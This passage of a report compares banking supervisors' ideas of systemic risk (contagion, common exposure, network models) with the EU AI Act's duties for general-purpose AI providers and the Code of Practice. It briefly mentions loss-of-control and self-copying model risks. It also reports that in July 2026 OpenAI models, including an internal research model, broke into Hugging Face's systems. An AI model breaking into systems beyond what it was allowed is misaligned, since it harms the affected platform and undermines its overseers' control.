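# Assessing systemic risk from general-purpose AI models: what bank supervision can and cannot contribute

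## What banking supervisors mean by systemic risk

In banking, systemic risk is the risk that the financial system as a whole stops working and seriously harms the wider economy. Most bank failures do not cause this. The owners lose their money, another bank takes over the customers, and payments go through the next morning. Banking supervisors, the public authorities that license banks and limit the risks they take, use the term only when firms can no longer borrow and people can no longer pay, whether because one failure has brought down others or because many banks made the same mistake. They have worked on defining and measuring such cases since the 1970s. European law now also uses the term for a danger from AI models.

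### What a bank's capital does

A bank lends out mostly borrowed money. A bank with €100 million of loans might have raised €92 million from depositors and other lenders and €8 million from shareholders, who bought shares and left profits in the business. The €8 million is the bank's capital. The bank has lent it out along with the rest, so it is not a cash reserve. Capital is useful because nobody can ask for it back, so losses fall on it first. If the bank loses €5 million on bad loans, its capital shrinks to €3 million and the depositors lose nothing. If it loses €10 million, it has €90 million of loans against €92 million of debt and is insolvent.

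Suppose instead that the bank loses only €2 million, and its supervisor wants capital of at least 8% of loans. The bank has €6 million of capital left and €98 million of loans. Since €6 million is 8% of €75 million, the bank has to shed €23 million of loans unless it finds new shareholders. That is more than eleven times what it lost. (Actual rules weight each asset by its riskiness, which changes the figures but not the mechanism.) This heavy use of debt relative to capital, called leverage, is a large part of why trouble at one bank spreads to others.

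### From Herstatt to a legal definition

On 26 June 1974 the German supervisor withdrew the licence of Herstatt Bank, which had lost heavily on foreign exchange. The order came after the close of business in Germany, while New York was still open. Herstatt was only the country's 35th biggest bank, but several banks had already paid it in Deutschmarks and did not receive the dollars they were owed in return.

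Norman (2015), in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*, used the Bank of England's files to reconstruct the aftermath. Banks in New York held back payments until the relevant accounts were in credit, and on two or three consecutive days the clearing ran until one in the morning. The New York Clearing House then allowed its members to recall an international payment on the following business day. London banks refused to accept recallable payments from the Continent. The merchant bank Schroders told the Bank of England that raising six-month deposits now took half a day instead of five minutes. Yet in early July an official of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York counted only two or three recalls a day, all by small banks. Most of this disruption came from precautions that were sensible for the individual banks that took them.

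Central banks responded by setting up the Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors from different countries agree common standards. *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*, by the Paris economics museum Citéco, dates the committee's first recommendations on capital to 1988. By 1990 banks wanted to build international netting schemes, which offset the payments banks owe one another so that only the balances change hands. Central banks examined these schemes through the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation through which they cooperate. The BIS's *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990) argued that netting could contain systemic risk by shrinking what banks owed each other, but could also increase it by hiding those debts or concentrating them in one place, making one institution's failure more likely to damage the rest. At a minimum, the central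 banks wanted any scheme with many members to be able to finish the day's settlement even if the member owing it the most could not pay.

That document describes systemic risk as a chain of events that starts with a single failure. Ten years later, de Bandt and Hartmann's *Systemic risk*, a survey for the European Central Bank (ECB), kept this kind of contagion at the centre of the concept but added instability that strikes many institutions at once after a shock to the whole economy. The crisis that began in August 2007, and became a general panic when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, involved both. More than a year after Lehman's failure, the ECB's *The concept of systemic risk* (2009) still found no commonly accepted definition. It described three forms that could occur alone or together: contagion, shocks that hit many banks at once, and the unravelling of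 imbalances, such as a lending boom, that had built up over years.

The leaders of the G20 countries asked for guidance, and staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the BIS and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation across countries, wrote it. Their survey of national authorities showed that most G20 members had no formal definition of systemic risk either. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines it as a risk of disruption to financial services that stems from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production, jobs and trade. Under this definition, a crash in share prices qualifies if it weakens banks so much that they stop lending, but not if it merely makes people poorer.

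To judge how important an institution is to the system, the staff proposed three criteria:

- size, the volume of financial services it provides;
- substitutability, the ease with which others could provide those services if it failed;
- interconnectedness, its links with the rest of the system.

These main criteria measure the damage an institution's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail. The staff treated signs of weakness, such as high leverage, as supporting evidence. They also qualified the criterion of size, because a group of small institutions can matter as much as one very large one if they share a business model and get into difficulty together.

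The IMF, BIS and FSB staff also acknowledged how little they could measure. The ideal tool would combine a model of the economy with a map of the links between institutions, but even the most advanced countries were far from having one. Systemic importance depends on market conditions too, because when confidence is low, the failure of a minor bank can make people doubt all the others. The staff therefore expected judgements of degree rather than a strict division between systemic and harmless. They warned that publishing the criteria in too much detail would encourage firms to game them.

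EU lawmakers adopted the three criteria and most of the definition in *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to oversee the financial system as a whole. Article 2(c) defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy. In 2019 the EU reworded the clause to make clear that serious harm to a single member country's economy counts.

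### How trouble becomes systemic

The most direct channel is lending between banks. On any day some banks face more withdrawals than others, and borrowing from each other is cheaper than each hoarding cash. But these loans also allow contagion. If the bank described above, with its €8 million of capital, has lent €10 million to a bank that fails and repays nothing, it fails too, and the banks that lent to it face losses in turn.

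Banks can also get into trouble together because they share an exposure, even if they have no links to one another. If a hundred banks that have never lent to each other all hold mortgages in the same region, a fall in house prices there will hurt all of them at once. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report by the ESRB's scientific advisers, compares this to a biological system without diversity, which a single change in climate can destroy. Common exposure may well be a more important channel than direct links. In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000), Andrew Crockett, then head of the BIS, told a conference of supervisors that costly episodes of distress come "more often than not" from shared exposures rather than from the knock-on effects of one failure. This was a practitioner's judgement,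 but the crisis that began in 2007 did little to contradict it.

Forced sales spread losses among banks with a common exposure. The bank that had to sell €23 million of loans after losing €2 million will push down the price of such loans. Other banks holding the same kind must then mark down their own, which shrinks their capital, and they sell too. Lenders worsen the spiral by demanding more collateral as prices fall. The ECB found that such spirals played a significant part in the crisis. Banks in a spiral need not have contracts with one another, so a record of who owes what to whom would not show the connection.

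Bank runs happen because depositors can withdraw their money at any time, while the bank's loans are repaid over years. Even a sound bank cannot pay everyone at once, so anyone who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. Deposit insurance removes most of that motive, but people may still rush to withdraw if it covers only part of their deposits, as they did at the British lender Northern Rock in 2007. The more damaging run of those years took place among the banks themselves, out of public view. Banks could not tell which others held bad assets, so those with spare cash kept it, and lending between banks nearly stopped.

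Finally, the system can lose a service that nobody else can supply. The usual examples are clearing houses and payment networks, which other firms depend on even if they have not lent them money. Cecchetti and colleagues also cite a case from outside finance, in which a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers that people then had to repair by hand. A large bank can also supply a service that others cannot replace. In October 2008 Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, asked the chairman of the Royal Bank of Scotland how long the bank could keep going. By Darling's account, which Norman quotes, he replied, "A couple of hours, maybe." After that its cash machines would have stopped working. In the days before the rescue, banks in London had again been delaying payments to one another, 34 years after Herstatt.

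In a real crisis these channels overlap. If many small banks have all lent to one large bank and it fails, they suffer from contagion and from a common exposure at the same time. Observers therefore cannot identify the channel just from the fact that banks got into trouble together, and the remedies differ. A limit on how much one bank may lend another can reduce contagion, but it does not reduce the risk from a hundred banks holding the same mortgages.

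### Sound banks in an unsound system

Supervisors had traditionally worked bank by bank. This approach, called microprudential supervision, aims to keep each institution from failing, mainly to protect its depositors. Macroprudential supervision aims to limit the cost to the economy when large parts of the financial system fail. The term "macroprudential" dates from 1979, when central bankers were worried about the pace of lending to developing countries, but for two decades it was used mostly among central bankers. Crockett compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor gives each security separate and equal attention, while a macroprudential supervisor is concerned with the performance of the whole portfolio and so has to consider which securities will fall together.

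Crockett gave two reasons not to equate a sound banking system with a system of sound banks. First, supervisors who try to prevent every failure protect banks from the consequences of their own decisions, and an occasional failure does no great harm anyway. The second, more fundamental reason is that what is prudent for one bank can be ruinous when all of them do it. For example, it is prudent for a bank to tighten its lending in a recession, but if every bank does so, firms that would have survived fail, and the banks' remaining loans get worse.

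Systemic risk is greatest near the top of a boom, but it is hard to see then because asset prices are high, defaults are few and the usual indicators of risk are at their lowest. Crockett wanted banks to build up their defences in good years and draw on them in bad ones. Ten years later, the BIS's *Systemic risk* (2010) presented this approach as one half of a general programme. The other half was to limit the damage from links and common exposures at any one moment.

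After the financial crisis, EU lawmakers accepted the case for supervising the financial system as a whole. They wrote in the preamble to the 2010 regulation that supervision had failed to anticipate macroprudential developments and to prevent excessive risks from accumulating. They kept the supervisors of individual institutions and added the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which collects data from across the system and issues warnings and recommendations. An authority that receives a recommendation must act on it or explain why it hasn't, but the ESRB cannot give orders to a bank. Capital rules changed as well. In 2000, banks with the same risks had the same minimum capital requirement, regardless of their importance to the economy. The largest international banks must now hold extra capital.

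### Putting a number on a bad day

To set capital, a bank or its supervisor needs to estimate how much the bank could lose. For example, over 100 trading days, a large bank might make money or lose at most €10 million on 95 days, with a loss of exactly €10 million on the worst of those 95. On the other five days, it might lose €12, €14, €16, €18 and €40 million.

Value-at-risk is the loss that the bank exceeds only with a stated small probability. With the probability at 5%, it is €10 million here, since the bank lost more than that on five days in a hundred. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases. The bank lost €100 million in total on those five days, so its expected shortfall is €20 million. If it had lost €340 million on the worst day instead of €40 million, expected shortfall would have been €80 million. Value-at-risk would still have been €10 million, because it does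 not depend on how far losses exceed that threshold.

Neither figure shows whether banks will suffer their losses at the same time, a weakness that matters more for systemic risk. A second bank might have exactly the same list of losses as the bank in the original example. If both banks' five worst days fall on the same dates, together they lose €80 million on the worst day. If the dates differ, the most they can lose in a day is €50 million. In either case, each bank reports a value-at-risk of €10 million and an expected shortfall of €20 million, so a supervisor reading the two reports separately could not tell the cases apart. The historical data used in the calculation are a further problem. Crockett complained that banks based value-at-risk on short-term extrapolations or, at best, long-run averages, neither of which shows that a boom is about to end.

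The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) object that this ties the risk to what a single model can do, when research on finance has looked for it in the interactions between institutions. Could supervisors' measures of contagion, interconnectedness and tail dependence (how likely one party is to suffer an extreme loss when another does) inform the Act's duties for developers of these models, and who could compute those measures?

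## What EU law requires of providers of general-purpose AI models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no category for systemic risk. It sorted uses of AI by how dangerous they were, banning a few and setting strict rules for a "high-risk" group, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of all applications. Companies that trained the underlying models only had to cooperate with those that built products from them. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes how this changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT days before national governments settled their negotiating position in December 2022, and by January it had more than 100 million users. Negotiators argued through 2023 about whether to regulate the models themselves. In December 2023 they agreed on duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops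 it and places it on the EU market, and on further duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". They drew partly on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which already used that phrase. The term therefore seems to have reached the AI Act through platform law at least as much as through bank supervision.

### Reading the definition

Point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

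High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, so the threshold rises whenever a developer releases a better model. It is harder to say what makes a risk "specific" to these capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. If a whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must be specific to advanced models, the definition excludes a great deal, because older models can also help attackers. If the definition covers any risk from a capability that advanced models have, even one they share with older models, it includes ordinary factual errors. They conclude, with some regret, that the law supports a middle reading, in which the most advanced models must make the risk significantly greater than less advanced ones do. Help with building a biological weapon would qualify if the newest models gave attackers much more of it than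 older models do.

This reading excludes some dangers that a bank supervisor would notice early. Suppose a thousand hospitals use one model to summarise patients' notes, and it omits the same drug allergy at all of them. If older models make that mistake just as often, the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and does not count as systemic, however many patients it harms. In banking, ordinary mortgages could bring down a hundred banks together if the banks all held them in the same region.

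The condition about the EU market comes from the Act's legal basis, which is the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. On a narrow view, only commercial effects would count. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader view, in which fundamental rights are part of what defines the EU market, though they admit that the wording does not settle the matter. Banking law also refers to the internal market and the real economy, but a banking crisis causes losses in production and jobs, whereas large-scale discrimination by an AI model may have no readily measurable market effect.

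The value chain runs from the provider to the companies that build products on its model, and on to their customers. Hacker and colleagues describe spread along this chain as vertical, in contrast to the horizontal spread among users that concerns the DSA. The closest banking concept is common exposure, since one flaw in the provider's model can reach everyone further down the chain at the same time. Contagion, in which one company's failure causes the next, would run sideways. The definition neither mentions nor excludes it. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, passed harmful instructions to other companies' agents, a lawyer could reasonably argue that the harm had spread across the value chain.

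Article 3 also defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A provider can work this out for its own model without learning whether other models would fail on the same day. The supervisor in the earlier example had the same problem, because it had two banks' value-at-risk figures but not the dates of their losses.

The preamble, which helps courts interpret the Act but imposes no duties, comes closer to the banking idea of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists examples including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, models that copy themselves, and the risk that one event "could lead to a chain reaction" affecting up to an entire city, field of activity or community. It also mentions "the effects of interaction and tool use", but the examples it gives are control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure.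 Lawmakers evidently had cascades in mind, but they did not specify how to measure them.

### Which models the duties cover

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

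In practice, the first route depends heavily on the law's presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 317 years for that, and ten thousand such chips would need just under twelve days. *Recital 111* of the law counts computation used to generate synthetic training data and for later fine-tuning, as well as the main training run. It treats the figure as an initial threshold and training compute as only one approximation of what a model can do.

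A provider can contest the presumption. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the provider must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues would make the presumption easier to contest. They argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because otherwise a model with near-perfect safeguards would count as systemically risky merely for being advanced. That is a sensible reading of the definition, but Recital 111 would treat any model with high-impact capabilities as presenting systemic risk.

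When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. The first four, listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The other three, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are the model's performance on benchmarks, including its autonomy and the tools it can use; its reach among businesses; and its number of registered end-users. Autonomy and tools could matter a good deal for agents. The Commission notes in its guidance that either can be decisive in designating the model an agent is built on.

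Under the criterion on business reach, the law presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This does not classify the model by itself, since it settles only one of the criteria that the Commission weighs. The user count is the closest the Act comes to measuring interconnectedness, but it is crude because it ignores how much each business depends on the model. Ten thousand small firms that use a model to answer emails would meet the threshold, while nine payment networks that could not operate without it would not. The count also leaves out the customers of those businesses. Nothing in the annex corresponds to substitutability, the criterion for banks that measures how easily others could take over a service.

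### The four duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission and meet four further duties. The first three are in the text of *Article 55*, and Kutterer gives the fourth:

- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
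- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", including their sources, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The first duty resembles a stress test of a single bank. The second is much wider, because risks "at Union level" from a model's "use" could include many customers failing together. If the binding text covers contagion, it does so through this second duty. But the duty falls on each provider separately. A provider knows its direct customers but may not know who depends on them, and it has no right to see a competitor's customer list. Similarly, a bank that must report its own mortgages cannot tell how many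 other banks hold the same kind.

The third duty may provide only limited data on real failures, because the threshold for reporting is high. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. An outage that stopped work at thousands of companies for a day might meet none of these conditions, even though it would be one of the year's more informative events for a bank supervisor interested in common exposure.

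### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 does not specify how a provider should carry out its assessment. The Code of Practice of July 2025, drafted by independent experts, sets out the steps, and providers can choose whether to sign it.

Signing the code of practice gives providers less legal protection than following harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only these standards bring a presumption of conformity, under which regulators start by assuming that a provider has met the law. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues write that signatories benefit from the presumption, but the clause in activeMind.legal's *Article 55* grants it only for standards. Under the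 same clause, providers that follow neither a standard nor an approved code must show the Commission that another method is adequate.

A signatory first writes a framework document on how it will manage systemic risk, and then identifies the risks of each model. Appendix 1 specifies four risks that it must always include. The model might help people develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. People might lose control of the model and be unable to direct it or shut it down. It might make cyberattacks easier, or harmfully manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

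The provider must also look for other risks, starting from five broad types that match the harms in the legal definition, from damage to public health to damage to society at large. To decide whether a risk is systemic, it checks the risk against the elements of the legal definition and then against six contributing characteristics. Two are whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities and whether it grows with the model's reach. The others are speed, compounding effects, difficulty of reversal, and asymmetric impact, where a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm. A bank run would score highly on speed, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal.

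Next comes analysis, which has five parts:

1. The provider gathers model-independent information, such as research literature, market analyses, records of past incidents and the views of experts.
2. It evaluates the model itself, to find out what it can do and what it tends to do.
3. In risk modelling, it works out the pathways by which the model could lead to the harm in question.
4. It estimates how probable and how severe that harm is. The estimate can be a number, but the Code also accepts a qualitative judgement.
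5. It monitors the model after release and revises the analysis in the light of what it learns.

The provider then decides whether each risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers it has defined in advance, mainly in terms of capabilities. A tier might be the point at which a model could give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. The provider leaves a margin for error and takes its safeguards into account. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. It sets all this out in a report to the AI Office before it places the model on the market.

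The Code also covers who inside the company is responsible for these decisions. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) analyses the relevant commitment, which divides responsibility into four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Each role needs enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company with these roles in place would have someone to do the calculations that banking supervisors have in mind, if asked.

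### Where contagion could enter

A provider could choose to add measures of contagion and common exposure to this procedure without any change to the law. In identifying risks, it could list the simultaneous failure of the hospitals that use its model as a risk to public health, and cite compounding effects as a characteristic of that risk. Appendix 1 includes a model's interactions with other AI systems, and its numbers of business users and end-users, among the possible sources of systemic risk. The model-independent information could include figures on which industries depend on the model. Risk modelling could trace how a failure spreads from one company's agent to the next. The final estimate could give the probability that a hundred customers fail in the same hour, which cannot be calculated from an average failure rate.

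The provider would have to do this voluntarily. The Code does not require a map of who depends on whom, an estimate of how quickly users could switch to another model, or a calculation of whether one provider's model fails when another's does. Such a risk would also have to be specific to advanced capabilities, and the hospital example suggests that many would not be. The tiers are a further obstacle, because a model can become far more important to the economy while its capabilities stay the same.

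### Is systemic risk a property of one model?

Hacker and colleagues think the Act has this backwards, and they describe four levels at which AI can cause systemic harm. At the first, many applications rely on a single model, so one bias distorts hiring, lending and content moderation together. At the second, several models fail at the same time because their developers used similar data or designs, or because agents interact. At the third, models operate inside large platforms. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced sexualised images of people without their consent on a large scale. At the fourth, an institution builds a model into its decisions, as when police forces decide where to patrol using predictions that reproduce past bias.

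The Act deals with the first level reasonably well, provided the flaw is found only in advanced models. No one is clearly responsible for the second level, because each provider assesses its own model and the harm comes from several. Bank supervisors can contribute most at this second level, because they have spent decades measuring whether institutions fail together.

Hacker and colleagues also object to the phrase "most advanced". They call the result a moving target because a model can lose its classification when a competitor releases a better one, even though the same people still use it in the same way. Less advanced models have also already done serious harm. The "nudification" apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes used image models well behind the frontier. The Code also leaves discrimination and large-scale false information off its list of specified risks. Providers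 may still identify these risks under the five broad types, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that many will.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the Digital Services Act (DSA). It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and requires each of them to assess four kinds of risk: illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm to public health and minors, including gender-based violence. A platform stays covered as long as it has that many users, however old it is, and nobody has to show an effect on the market. This is the better design for harms that depend on reach, but it also has weaknesses, some of which Hacker and colleagues report. The DSA doesn't define systemic risk, so political pressure and negotiation with the platforms can shape what the term covers. Experts from different disciplines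 can also model the same risk in incompatible ways, and there is no agreed method of choosing between their models. The DSA, too, examines one company at a time, and a count of users shows how many people a failure would reach but not whether two platforms would fail together.

Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the idea of systemic risk in finance rests on well-documented crises, while in the AI Act it mostly stands for not knowing what general-purpose models will do to society. In Carey's view, the Act turns that ignorance into a yes-or-no category and leaves providers to decide much of what the category contains. Carey also sees a gap between models and the systems companies build from them. A model's risk may be recognised but cause harm through a system that escapes close oversight because it is not on the Act's high-risk list.

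Some of this would also have been true of banking, where supervisors went ahead without an agreed definition. But they had centuries of bank failures to debate, while the Commission has no comparable record for the worst harms on the Code's list.

That lack of experience is also the best defence of the Act. A release that helped someone to start an epidemic would be a catastrophe the first time it happened, so lawmakers could not wait for a record of losses. They needed a test that a regulator can apply early. A developer knows how much compute it has used before it releases a model, whereas the links between the model and its users form only after release. Hacker and colleagues accept part of this argument, agreeing that a clear threshold can spare small companies and direct enforcement to the most likely sources of harm. But they want the law to present the threshold as a practical choice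 about whom to regulate, and to stop implying that only the most advanced models can cause systemic harm.

The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. A capable model can help a terrorist even if nobody else depends on it, so a map of who depends on the model would add little to the assessment. But if a thousand hospitals share a fault because they use the same model, an assessor mostly needs that map, and the model's capabilities may hardly matter. The Act uses one definition of systemic risk for both dangers, and its drafters designed it for dangers that come from a model's capabilities.

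### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some providers, describes supervision during the first year as very cooperative. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

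The AI Office has also opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel through which companies that build on a model can report problems. This last channel could help measure common exposure, because reports from many companies in the same week would point to a shared fault. The Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, so its AI Office is well placed to ask competing providers the same question and compare their answers.

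The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, but it requires the Commission to assess whether codes of practice cover the duties in Article 55 and to publish its view of whether the codes are adequate. It also gives the AI Office, rather than national authorities, sole charge of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and of AI systems inside very large platforms and search engines. For systems inside these platforms and search engines, the risk assessment under the DSA comes first.

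These changes narrow the gap that Carey described, because one authority can now follow some risks from the model into the product. The gap remains where one company builds on another's model. National authorities also continue to supervise certain systems that financial institutions provide. If several banks built their credit checks on the same outside model, the AI Office would supervise the model and national authorities would supervise the banks' systems. Anyone trying to assess the banks' shared dependence in full would need information from both.

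The compute threshold is still 10^25 operations in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, although Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the figure when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission can do so by delegated act, without a new law.

Enforcement has also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that a company never releases. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role. Article 3 exempts models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market, but the duty to assess systemic risk extends to risks from a model's development. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside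 the Act.

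## Theoretical models: how failures spread and why they coincide

A provider that chose to include contagion in its risk assessment under the Code of Practice would need a model of how one failure causes another. Economists have been building such models for banks for more than twenty-five years. Tests on real balance sheets suggest that banks fail together mainly because they hold similar assets, and only rarely because one bank's default bankrupts the next. In August 2026, two Federal Reserve economists adapted this theory to AI agents.

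### How insurance can spread a crisis

*Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) first explains why banks hold deposits with one another. The model has four regions, whose banks can hold a short-term asset, which keeps its value, or a long-term asset, which earns more but loses value if sold early. Some depositors need their money early and others late, and no region knows in advance how many early withdrawals it will face. Total early withdrawals across the four regions are always the same, because two regions have many whenever the other two have few. Banks therefore place deposits in other regions and draw on them when their own customers withdraw more than usual. As long as the total stays constant, this arrangement insures everyone perfectly.

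Now suppose withdrawals rise slightly in one region and do not fall anywhere else. The deposits that banks hold with one another can only redistribute existing cash, so some bank has to sell long-term assets at a loss. Every bank tries to avoid this by first withdrawing its deposits from other banks. Those withdrawals cancel out, and the troubled region is left short of cash. If its banks fail, the banks that hold deposits there lose money too.

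Whether the crisis spreads depends on which regions hold deposits in which others. If every region has deposits in every other, each one sells a few long-term assets and no other region fails. If each region has deposits only in a neighbouring region, the neighbour takes the whole loss, may fail, and passes the loss on. Allen and Gale found that the same initial shock caused a crisis that spread in the sparse pattern but not in the complete one. The crisis also did not spread when there were too few links to connect one group of regions to another.

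Allen and Gale deliberately left out panic. They assumed that everyone is fully informed, so nobody runs on one bank just because another has failed. The model therefore cannot produce precautionary disruption like that which followed Herstatt's failure. Allen and Gale thought it came closest to the American banking crises of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, though they did not intend it to describe any particular crisis.

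### Working out who pays whom

A model with four identical regions is too simple to compare with a real banking system. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) gives a method for calculating what banks pay each other under any pattern of debts. Each bank pays in full if it can. Otherwise it hands over everything it has, and its creditors share this in proportion to what it owes them.

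In a chain of three banks, suppose A owes B 10 but holds only 4, and B owes C 10 and holds 3 besides its claim on A. B looks sound, with assets of 13 against debts of 10, until A pays only 4. B then has 7, all of which it pays to C. A's shortfall of 6 has used up B's capital of 3, and C bears the other 3.

As a formula, the payment by bank i is

pᵢ = min(what i owes, cᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ pⱼ)

where cᵢ is what the bank holds apart from its claims on other banks, and aⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts that it owes to bank i. A chain is easy to solve from one end to the other. Real debts often run in circles, so that A's payment depends on C's, C's on B's, and B's on A's. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. To find it, one assumes at first that everybody pays in full, works out what each bank could then afford, and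 repeats the calculation until the payments stop changing. In the example, the first round gives 4 for A and 10 for B. The second lowers B's payment to 7, and the third changes nothing.

This method unrealistically assumes that creditors in a bankruptcy receive whatever is left immediately and at no cost. In their survey *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Glasserman and Young (2016) point out that real bankruptcies involve legal costs and delays, and that some creditors rank ahead of others. A crisis can also begin with a loss of confidence, before anyone has missed a payment. Kusnetsov, in a thesis on clearing models, showed that treating all debts as due on the same date can understate systemic risk.

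### Why dense links absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Allen and Gale's result seems to favour as many links as possible, but in Gai and Kapadia's *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2010), an earlier paper with the same title as the survey, extra links made crises both rarer and more severe. Gai and Kapadia called such a system "robust-yet-fragile". Suppose a bank with €8 million of capital has lent €20 million equally to other banks, and that a failed borrower repays nothing. If the bank has two borrowers, a single failure costs it €10 million and bankrupts it. If it has ten, each failure costs €2 million, and it takes four to use up its capital. A dense network therefore stops most crises at the start. If several banks do fail, however, nearly every other bank has lent to more than one of them, which makes the crisis more severe.

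*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) calculates where the benefit ends. In the simplest case, n identical banks, each with capital w, have all borrowed the same amount from one another, and one suffers a loss X. The others survive as long as X is less than n × w, the capital of the whole system. With ten banks and €8 million of capital each, the limit is €80 million, because the bank that suffers the loss absorbs the first €8 million and the other nine can absorb €72 million. Below the limit, this fully connected network has fewer failures than any other. Above it, all ten banks fail, whereas some could survive in a network of loosely connected clusters. *Financial Contagion Revisited* (2017), a follow-up to Allen and Gale's paper, likewise finds that fully connected networks are more robust to small shocks but that large shocks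 are more likely to bring down every bank in them.

The catastrophic case requires very large loans, because a lender cannot lose more than it lent. For each of the nine banks to lose €8 million, each must have lent its entire capital to the one that failed. Banking rules forbid this. Glasserman and Young explain that the Basel Committee limits a bank's exposure to any one counterparty to 25% of its core capital, or 15% between the most important international banks. At 25%, the failure of one bank could cost each of the others in the example at most €2 million. At least four would have to fail to bring down a fifth, and we would still need to explain why those four had failed at the same time.

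The number of links between banks can also be a poor guide to how failures spread. Nier and colleagues (2007), whose simulations the survey reports, added links while keeping each bank's total borrowing from the others fixed. The number of failures rose, fell, rose again and fell again. When they instead increased the share of banks' assets lent to other banks, failures rose and then levelled off. The amounts lent seem to matter more than the number of links. The AI Act's count of business users has the same weakness.

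Real banking systems are also far from uniform. Among 1,802 German banks, Craig and von Peter (2014) identified a core of 45 that lent heavily to one another and connected the rest. In the Dutch system, trouble was most likely to spread through the core banks, but a study found that their average capital buffer was only a third to a half as large as that of the other banks.

### Tests on real balance sheets

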